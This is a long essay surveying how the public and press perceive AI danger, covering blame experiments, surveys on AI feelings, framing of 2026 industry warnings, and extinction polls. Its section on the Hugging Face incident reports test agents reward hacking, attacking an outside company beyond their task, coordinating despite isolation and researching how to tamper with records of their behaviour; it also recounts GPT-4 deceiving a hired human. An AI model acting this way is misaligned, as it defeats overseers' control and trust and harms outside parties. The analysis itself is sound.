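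*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports another set of experiments, in which the AI behaves more like a villain. In one, 50 people were told about a user who asks an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45, and about a quarter of the reasons they gave concerned intent or foresight. In a second study, participants who read that the AI had decided for itself to seek power, and hacked the accounts to get it, gave it an average blame rating of 73. Those who read that it had only set out to make money as asked gave it 74.

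So a desire for power did not increase how much people blamed the AI. Perhaps people care little about motive once a machine has stolen from them, or perhaps they had already assumed a bad one. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the accounts, people blamed the human more than they had blamed the AI for the same choice, with an average rating of 94.

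None of these researchers described an indifferent AI that kills people and then asked participants whether it hates people, and whether readers would go as far as inferring hatred appears to be untested. In an easy test, participants would read that the machine has no feelings about people either way, then say whether it killed on purpose, whether it wanted its victims dead, and what it would do with survivors who were no longer in its way. If many expected it to hunt the survivors down, they would have turned indifference into hostility. For now, it is a plausible guess that people would do this, and the Jarvis results suggest that they would do it only partly.

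### Whether people think an AI can feel

Most people understand hatred as a feeling, so belief in a hateful AI might depend on the belief that AI can feel. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 US adults whether AI can have subjective experience, meaning a point of view of its own from which it sees or hears things and feels, for example, pleasure or pain.

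| Median probability that an AI with subjective experience exists | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The average answers for 2024 were higher than the medians, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority in each group gave much higher probabilities. The survey took place in May 2024, so people may answer differently after two more years of talking to chatbots. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation didn't state the exact topic, so enthusiasts for machine consciousness are less likely to have dominated the sample.

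Most of the public and most researchers evidently didn't think that the AI of the time felt anything. But 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Neither group had a consensus on whether such systems would treat humanity more morally.

Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask people why they linked feeling with danger. People might fear that machines will resent how they are treated, or they might equally worry that a machine that feels would have its own interests to defend or seem harder to predict. An AI could also be hostile without having feelings.

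### Fear of change, or of losing one's place

People may fear what AI will do to the world they know, rather than the machine's motives. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that most people have always feared change. In his experience, people are vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. They can usually dismiss the description as science fiction, but language models such as ChatGPT made that harder because people could see part of the strange future already working.

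Hanson supports this by arguing that the future was never going to share our values. Human cultures are highly malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, our descendants will soon be more powerful than we are and have values we would find alien, perhaps while we are still alive. In his view, the feared takeover by a single self-improving AI differs from this mainly in three ways: the descendants are machines, the change is implausibly fast, and obsolete humans are less likely to keep their property. He complains that people who fear AI more than their own descendants can't say much about why those descendants would share more of their values.

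Hanson gives too little weight to the possibility that everybody might die. A person can accept that their grandchildren will have strange values and still object to a machine that would kill those grandchildren. A general fear of change also doesn't explain well why many people who worry about AI welcome almost every other new technology. It may explain the wider public's fear better, but even there it explains only why people dread AI. To explain why they also see intentions in it, we have to add that a vague dread is easier to hold on to when people can picture an enemy.

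Fear of losing work or status is more specific. A clerk whose firm is replacing staff with software has a grievance against the firm's managers, but may find it easier to picture a machine that is out to get people like him. Others may simply dislike the thought that humans will no longer be the cleverest beings around. None of these explanations shows that AI is safe, because people can fear a real danger for a bad reason. (Critics bring the charge of anthropomorphism against the technical argument for AI risk as well, for supposedly giving machines human drives.)

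### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If people see hatred in a machine because they see a humanlike mind in it, then changing how humanlike it seems should change how much they fear it, even if nothing else changes. A human voice or erratic behaviour should increase the fear, and a clear explanation of how the system works should reduce it.

People who fear change should be almost as uneasy about a perfectly obedient AI that transforms daily life in ten years as about a hostile one. They should also tend to oppose genetic engineering and nuclear power, which are Hanson's examples of change that the public resisted. A promise that the AI doesn't hate them shouldn't comfort them much. Fear about work should be greatest in the occupations that AI threatens most, and it should fall when people have a secure income. A secure income wouldn't heal wounded pride, so researchers would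 have to measure that separately.

An experiment could compare these causes. One group would read about a friendly AI that changes everything, another about a resentful AI in a world that otherwise stays the same, and a third about an AI that takes people's jobs and does nothing else. The researchers would have to ask participants what they think the machine wants as well as how afraid they are, because a single question about worry would not distinguish the causes.

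The answers about danger that Dreksler and colleagues collected slightly favour the explanation that people fear a humanlike mind. Both of the machines that people compared would be new and could take jobs, and the stated difference is that one of them has feelings. Someone who feared only change or unemployment would have little reason to think that one more dangerous, unless a machine with feelings seemed the bigger change. Both explanations can also be true, since worry about work or change may make people anxious and anthropomorphism may lead them to imagine a machine that means them harm.

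## How commentators and the press frame the danger

Most people have never seen an AI do anything dangerous, so they learn about the danger mainly from commentators and the press. Framing an issue means presenting it so that certain causes, culprits and remedies stand out. A frame for AI danger usually includes a culprit, a motive, an image and a remedy, and the remedy tends to follow from the other three. For example, a reader who pictures an escaped monster will want AI contained more securely, while one who pictures a careless company will want inspections or lawsuits.

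The Frankenstein story has also been used to argue both for and against regulating AI. Hale's *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (14 September 2026) covered US lawmakers who wanted AI guardrails before the midterm elections. In that headline the inventor's own alarm is a reason to regulate. Within days Vice-President JD Vance used the story to argue against regulation. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told AI companies on a podcast, according to NDTV's *'Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation'*. He dismissed the idea of "a one-world governance structure" and said that companies should instead hand over the tools that others need to defend themselves.

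In both versions, the maker is to blame and the monster's motive plays no part. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, also paid little attention to monsters. He called Vance's position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

### The warnings of September 2026

Vance was responding to a week of warnings from inside the AI industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He gave his reasons on X in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

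The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* summarizes what Coxon wrote. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic had grasped them but raced anyway because it believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He hoped US companies would agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

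Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He also put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying the company was "trying its best".

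Hubinger gave his number without a villain or an image to illustrate it, and other people presented it differently when they repeated it. Tom's Hardware joked that the odds were slightly worse than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. A columnist in Cyprus Mail (2026) wrote that "AI experts" had claimed there was a 10% possibility of destruction unless somebody curtailed AI's progress. If he meant Hubinger's number, he attributed one man's personal estimate to AI experts in general.

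On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly while governments work out rules. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, adds that many people doubt this. It also reports that President Trump responded by calling the idea of AI taking over and destroying humanity a hoax, and by saying that AI will do more for the economy than oil or gold. Coxon meanwhile revised his forecast. He now thought slowing down could cut the risk to zero, though only with radical action, and admitted that he found it very hard to describe specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone.

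### Ten pieces compared

Columnists disagree about what the danger is as well as how big it is. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (The Patriot Post, 2026), Rich Lowry argues that people who have seen *The Terminator* are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, and that they could presumably unplug an AI that has no body. He finds the threat of criminals and terrorists using AI tools more believable, and he fears that a slowdown in AI development would let China overtake the United States.

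Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, also worries more about people. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the species would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. Aakash Singh Rathore, who wrote the book *Will AI Murder Us All*, disputes the first argument in the Hindustan Times article *Aakash Singh Rathore*. He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that a machine could be brilliant at solving problems and not care about human pain. If the thesis is right, Franzen's first argument fails. His second might survive, but only if the AIs on people's side were loyal.

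Daushvili (2026), a family therapist, sees the fear as a reflection of human society in *The Dawning of the Second Enlightenment*. She asks why people find it so hard to imagine intelligence without hierarchy, and answers that modern societies treat greater intelligence as a licence for greater authority, then fear the idea of something more intelligent than themselves. She accepts that questions about controlling AI are legitimate, and an account of why people fear domination can't show that a particular machine is harmless.

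A Cyprus Mail columnist thought it fair to get an AI's side, so he asked ChatGPT whether it could destroy humanity. ChatGPT replied that he should first clear away the "science-fiction version", then described how an AI could harm people without hating them. He found this compelling, but it was the standard account from the AI safety literature, which ChatGPT could have repeated whether or not it was true of ChatGPT itself.

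The table lists these pieces with a few others from September to November 2026. They were chosen for variety and are not a representative sample. "Motive" means the motive of the culprit, who is usually human.

| Piece | Culprit | Motive | Image | Remedy | Account of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, in The Free Press Journal | OpenAI and Anthropic | At Anthropic, getting there before someone less careful | Gambling with lives | Agreements to slow down, perhaps a temporary ban | Not specified |
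| Amodei, in Digi24 | The pace of AI development | None given | A swarm taking over the internet | Coordination and regulation | Not specified |
| Rathore, in Hindustan Times | Companies and governments | Fear that a rival will get ahead | A filter that destroys civilizations before they reach the stars | Cultivating empathy and care | Indifference, with some misuse |
| Vance, in NDTV | AI companies | None given | Frankenstein | Stop, or share defensive tools | Not specified |
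| Daushvili | Human belief in hierarchy | Wish for authority | The smartest being in the room | Collaboration with AI | None; the fear is largely projection |
| Cyprus Mail | Loosely set objectives | None | A fair hearing for the accused | Tighter objectives | Indifference, with some misuse |
| PJ Media | The machine | Contempt in Grok's speech, obstacles to a goal in ChatGPT's answer | Darth Vader and the Terminator | None | Hostility as a joke, then indifference |
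| Lowry, in The Patriot Post | Criminals, terrorists and rival states | Malice | Skynet | Guard weapons and laboratories, keep developing AI | Misuse; he dismisses hostility |
| Franzen | People who use AI as a weapon | Wish to oppress or kill | Humans turning AI on one another | Political agreements and defensive AI | Misuse |
| Trump, in Digi24 | Unnamed hoaxers | None given | A hoax; a bigger boom than oil | None needed | None |

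The idea of an AI that hates people appears mostly in the work of writers who don't believe it. The hateful speech in PJ Media's column came from a chatbot that a user had goaded, and Lowry brings up Skynet to reject it. Rathore and ChatGPT mention an evil machine only to say that the real danger lies elsewhere. Coxon and Amodei give the machine no motive at all. The ten pieces were hand-picked, and another ten might not show this pattern, but it suggests that readers could encounter the idea of a hateful AI mainly in articles that argue against it.

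Cashmore tries to find a motive that doesn't require emotion. He points out that living things can survive without consciously wanting to, and that an AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could likewise develop a tendency to preserve itself. This would give it a reason to fight people without feeling anything about them, but the argument depends on competition between programs that Cashmore presents as hypothetical.

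### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a many-step task without a person directing each step. In August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

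Many of the words the press chose for the Hugging Face incident implied a motive, though its scale needed no exaggeration. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* called the details "pretty disturbing stuff" and described a swarm that "did whatever it took" to achieve its goal. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) explained the new term to readers. A column in The Register used "rebel agent swarm" and "chilling logs" in its headline, and LampLighter (2026) shared it with readers of the Drudge Retort in *OpenAI's Rebel Agent Swarm Died Young*. Digi24 wrote that the agents had conspired.

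METR gives a more mundane explanation of what the agents were after. Many of them had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, which researchers call reward hacking. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had arrived at their answers, though METR's understanding is that OpenAI never put that check in place. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

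Earlier reporting gave a slightly different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites OpenAI's account, in which the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. The difference matters for prevention, because securing the solutions would stop agents seeking the answers but not agents trying to learn how the test is graded. Neither version involves a grudge against Hugging Face or its staff, and in both the agents would have had no reason to attack if they had already been given a passing score.

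The case is therefore an example of indifference, though it was not an innocent accident. METR describes agents that recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, and agents that researched how to tamper with the records of their own behaviour. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

METR states its conclusion about motive tentatively, using the word "seemed". The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. What an agent writes while working may not fully reveal what drives it. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI also had the right to remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted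 free use of OpenAI's models.

This evidence supports "did whatever it took" fairly well, but not "rebel", because the agents broke rules to get a score on the test that OpenAI had set them. The headlines also leave out the faulty tasks. Stronger containment is the obvious remedy for a rebellious swarm, but a reader who knows about the faulty tasks might also want someone to check that a test can be passed before setting thousands of agents to work on it.

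The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident* has "When AI Went Rogue" in its headline, but its text finds no evidence that the agents developed hatred, fear or a desire for world domination. It calls it troubling that the attack required none of them. A reader who sees only the headline may think the agents rebelled. The agents' own language adds to this impression. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others, and it is hard to read that line without imagining somebody excited behind it.

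In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had got past a test meant to keep out robots by hiring a human and pretending to have poor eyesight. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* checked this against the transcripts. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but the researchers had told it to hire someone, which Harari presented as the model's own idea. They also supplied the account, a false name and a credit card, and reminded the model of the plan when it lost track.

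### Counts of AI news

Because frightening headlines are easy to find, researchers have tried to measure news coverage of AI systematically. The best-known early study, published by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz in 2017, analyzed New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. Paid raters judged how optimistic or pessimistic passages about AI were, and which hopes and worries they expressed. Coverage increased sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years, as did worries about ethics and jobs.

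Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that companies had a great deal of influence over British news coverage of AI. They examined 760 articles from six outlets in the first eight months of 2018 for the Reuters Institute in Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement, and about a third of their sources came from industry.

Both counts predate ChatGPT, which was released at the end of 2022. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI in 2023, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi cite their work for the point that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Hilliard and two co-authors (2024) also complain of hyperbole and of too little attention to what AI can't do. The New York Times's optimistic coverage in 2016 is therefore not a good guide to press coverage in the September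 when Coxon resigned.

These counts also don't measure how often articles describe a machine that hates people, because "loss of control" in Fast and Horvitz's scheme would cover both that machine and one that is merely hard to stop. To measure this, raters would need to note whether an article attributes a motive to the machine, what the motive is, and whether the writer endorses or mocks the idea.

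### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

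Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophe, one about present harms and one about benefits, while a fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

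The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is the probability of a result at least that strong if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
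| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most ratings for present harms rose slightly or hardly moved, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

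This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and can direct it at only one danger at a time. Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", as quoted in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but objects to Hoes announcing it on social media as a finding about "sci-fi doom".

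The participants read only five headlines, though, and answered straight afterwards. The experiments can't show what months of coverage would do, or how it would affect the people who decide where money goes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this objection. It accepts that the finding counts against distraction in individuals, but treats questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention as still open. A minister who worries about every AI risk but has time for only one AI bill still has to choose what goes into it.

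### The charge that doom talk is marketing

When a company says its product could end the world, it also implies that the product is powerful. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that the spectre of an all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial to attack it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps and doubts several of them. Investment in AI and talk of extinction did rise together, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and the rush that followed alarmed people. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money distracts people from present harms. The paper does allow that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate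 themselves could have that effect.

By September 2026 critics were making a different version of the charge. Digi24 describes their suspicion that the leading companies want regulatory capture, meaning strict new rules, written to suit themselves, that would hold back smaller competitors. This is hard to reconcile with *Nature*'s complaint that the warnings are a trick to avoid regulation. Different companies might have different aims, or one company's aims might have changed over three years. But if critics would count either avoiding or obtaining regulation as proof of marketing, we learn little from the charge.

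Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but Coxon was leaving the company and accusing it, not promoting it. Vance opposed Amodei's remedy but accepted that he was sincere, since everyone Vance knew had told him that Amodei was "very earnest" and had no interest in regulatory capture.

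Companies do sometimes publish frightening stories that flatter their products, which suggests that some suspicion is reasonable. Harari's misleading account of GPT-4, for instance, is nearly identical to the one in OpenAI's own published description of the model, according to Nautilus.

Price replies that motives are mostly irrelevant. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled the engineers who warned that cold weather would damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, and seven people died. Price advises disregarding attacks on the character of those who give a warning, unless the attacks bear on whether the warning is credible. Critics would answer that a financial interest does bear on credibility. That objection applies to Amodei's warnings, but much less to similar warnings from university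 scientists.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid nearly everything, since anyone can imagine a disaster. He thinks the objection fails here because the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. He acknowledges that his case therefore depends on those experts' judgement. Unlike aircraft accident rates, their estimates are not measurements.

Commentators can also believe the warnings and still blame the companies. In the subtitle of *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes curbing Big Tech's concentrations of wealth as the way to avoid the catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts about the top misconception on catastrophic risk. In one of the selected answers, a respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was not "evil AI destroying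 humanity" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### The Terminator as an easy target

Some people who take the danger seriously worry that *The Terminator* does their argument more harm than good. Its story of a vengeful defence computer is easy to dismiss, and readers may think that dismissing it also answers the other arguments for AI risk. Lowry's column comes close to reasoning this way. He starts from Skynet's control of nuclear weapons and argues that nobody would repeat that mistake. But Coxon's warning, which Lowry quotes, was about systems that "can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", and such systems might not need anyone to give them weapons.

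Lowry also asks how a hostile AI could kill everyone, which is a reasonable question. Coxon admits he finds such scenarios hard to describe. If the people giving the warning don't describe a scenario, readers are likely to imagine one they have already seen in a film. Lowry notes in brackets that Skynet attacked only after people tried to deactivate it. He treats this as a plot detail, but such instrumental hostility is one of the main arguments for taking the danger seriously.

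Hilliard and her co-authors treat films as a cause of needless fear. They begin with *I, Robot* (2004), in which robots rebel, and say that stories like it have fuelled "mass hysteria". Their evidence is that almost 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but signing such a letter is weak evidence of hysteria. They also describe the threat as low because AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 3%, and skilled forecasters at 0.38%. Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude benchmark, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and by that standard either figure would be alarmingly high.

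*Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts said that portrayals of AI in popular culture polarize opinion and distract the public from what the technology can currently do. One of them extended the criticism to the thought experiments in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, saying that these stories are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. On this view, commentators who replaced the Terminator with a paperclip maximizer would still be drawing attention to a scenario because it makes a gripping story.

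Removing the film might not make the warning more persuasive either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for reasons unrelated to robots. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. The researchers argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They published this ten months before Coxon's posts, after which one poll seemed to show opinion shifting within a week. However, a sudden rise in worry is not the same as the lasting political pressure they found missing.

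## What the public says in polls

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. The share giving a worried answer has ranged from 27% to 73%, probably mostly because the questions differed, not because people changed their minds. The polls are also a poor measure of the fear of an AI that hates humanity, because pollsters have mostly asked whether people expect a catastrophe, not why an AI would cause one.

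### The main polls

The earliest polls compared here date from April 2023. YouGov, an online polling company, asked more than 20,000 adults about extinction by AI, then asked another 1,000 nearly the same question. YouGov returned to the subject in early 2026 but asked about "a technology" without naming AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that the magazine The Argument ran a few months later.

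Three more American polls followed the warnings from inside the AI industry in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out two weeks later. ABC News and the Washington Post then published an Ipsos poll, summarized in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

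Outside the United States, a poll by the research firm Russian Field and the science site Naked Science found that most Russians consider the threat of losing control of AI real, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). This result isn't directly comparable with the others, because losing control is a milder prospect than extinction.

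| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first | April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat) |
| YouGov, second | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | Much the same, after questions on extinction in general | 46% concerned (18% very, 28% somewhat) |
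| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 US adult citizens | How concerned people are that a technology will end the human race | 41% concerned (14% very, 26% somewhat, before rounding) |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
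| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | US adults | How great the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| Russian Field, in Komsomolskaya Pravda | 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Whether fears that AI may escape human control are well-founded or exaggerated | 59% well-founded (18% definitely, 41% rather), 31% exaggerated |

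The words in quotation marks come from the questionnaire, while the other entries paraphrase published accounts of the questions. News reports rounded Politico's 63% up to "about two-thirds". Komsomolskaya Pravda writes that more than 60% of Russians considered the fear well-founded, but its two figures add up to 59%.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "high risk"

People can be concerned about something they think probably won't happen, which is why they insure their houses against fire. "Somewhat concerned" is therefore an easy answer to give, and Quinnipiac made it easier still by saying only that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully say they were concerned, but would be unlikely to call the risk high.

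YouGov's second poll in 2023 covered nine possible causes of extinction, and its results give an idea of how readily people express concern. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI came fifth at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

Naming a cause also seems to increase concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The same effect could help explain why concern about "a technology" in 2026 was lower than concern about AI in 2023.

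Asking how likely extinction is doesn't give stable results either. In the second 2023 poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost as many as were concerned about it. Three years later, only 27% of The Argument's respondents called extinction likely. It would be odd if Americans had become that much calmer while AI became far more capable, so differences between the polls may explain some of the gap. The Argument polled only registered voters, and YouGov asked about AI in a list of threats that included nuclear weapons, which 70% thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

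The three polls from September and October 2026 agree much more closely if we count only the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned; in Politico's, 37% thought the risk was significant or destruction almost certain; and in the Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk. The larger headline figures also include people who chose a middle answer, "somewhat concerned" or "moderate". So roughly a third of Americans seem to rate the danger as serious, and about another third will acknowledge it if a poll offers a milder answer.

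Headlines can obscure this difference. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports the Politico poll accurately in the text, including the 22% who saw a very small risk or none. But the majority in the title depends on counting the 26% who called the risk moderate, who aren't necessarily terrified.

### Tests of the wording

YouGov's first poll drew complaints about the two questions asked just before the one on extinction. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and asked the other one later. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did, and asked only the rest how concerned they were. The total was again 46%, so the earlier questions had apparently not inflated it.

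YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' argument, and 60% with arguments from both sides. About a third of 1,000 people saw each version, so these gaps are too small to mean much. Support had been 69% for the version with the supporters' argument in the first poll, shortly after the open letter calling for the pause appeared. Differences in timing or sample may have mattered more than the arguments.

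The answers a poll offers can affect its results considerably. Politico's respondents could say that AI was good enough and development should pause, or that it should continue because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose Politico's pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

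### Why the table isn't a trend

The figures in the table cannot be read as a trend. They would mean that fear of extinction rose from 27% in June to 73% in September, then fell to 33% in October, and public opinion is very unlikely to have moved like that. Measuring a trend requires putting the same question to the same kind of sample at different times, and pollsters have done this only with more general questions about AI.

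One polling question is whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44% of Americans expected more harm in April 2025 and 55% did in March 2026. In September the share was 53%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a similar question, but people can also answer "equal amounts". The share seeing more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

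Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a shorter period but draws on two rounds of interviews with mostly the same people. In February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. In June and July, 39% did, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Americans became gloomier about AI between 2025 and early 2026, but their general view hardly changed after that. Quinnipiac's September figure was no higher than in March, even though Coxon and Amodei had spent weeks in the news by then. These questions don't mention extinction, so fear of it may have grown without affecting the answers.

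### Who worries most

Democrats and Republicans both report fear of extinction, although Democrats report more. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. The gap is wider in the Ipsos poll, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk.

Concern also varies with age, but not in the same direction everywhere. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. In Russia, by contrast, 68% of people over 60 found the fear of losing control well-founded, against 49% of those under 30. The questions differ, and either could appeal to one generation more than another. Even so, the contrast is a reason for caution about explaining the fear by something all young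 people share, such as growing up with films about robots.

The relationship between using AI and worrying about it seems to have reversed. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By 2026, non-users were more pessimistic about AI in general. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of them expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Perhaps the few people who used chatbots often in early 2023 were following the news about them closely, while the much larger group of users three years later includes many who just find them useful. The questions again differ, so this is a guess.

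### People or machines

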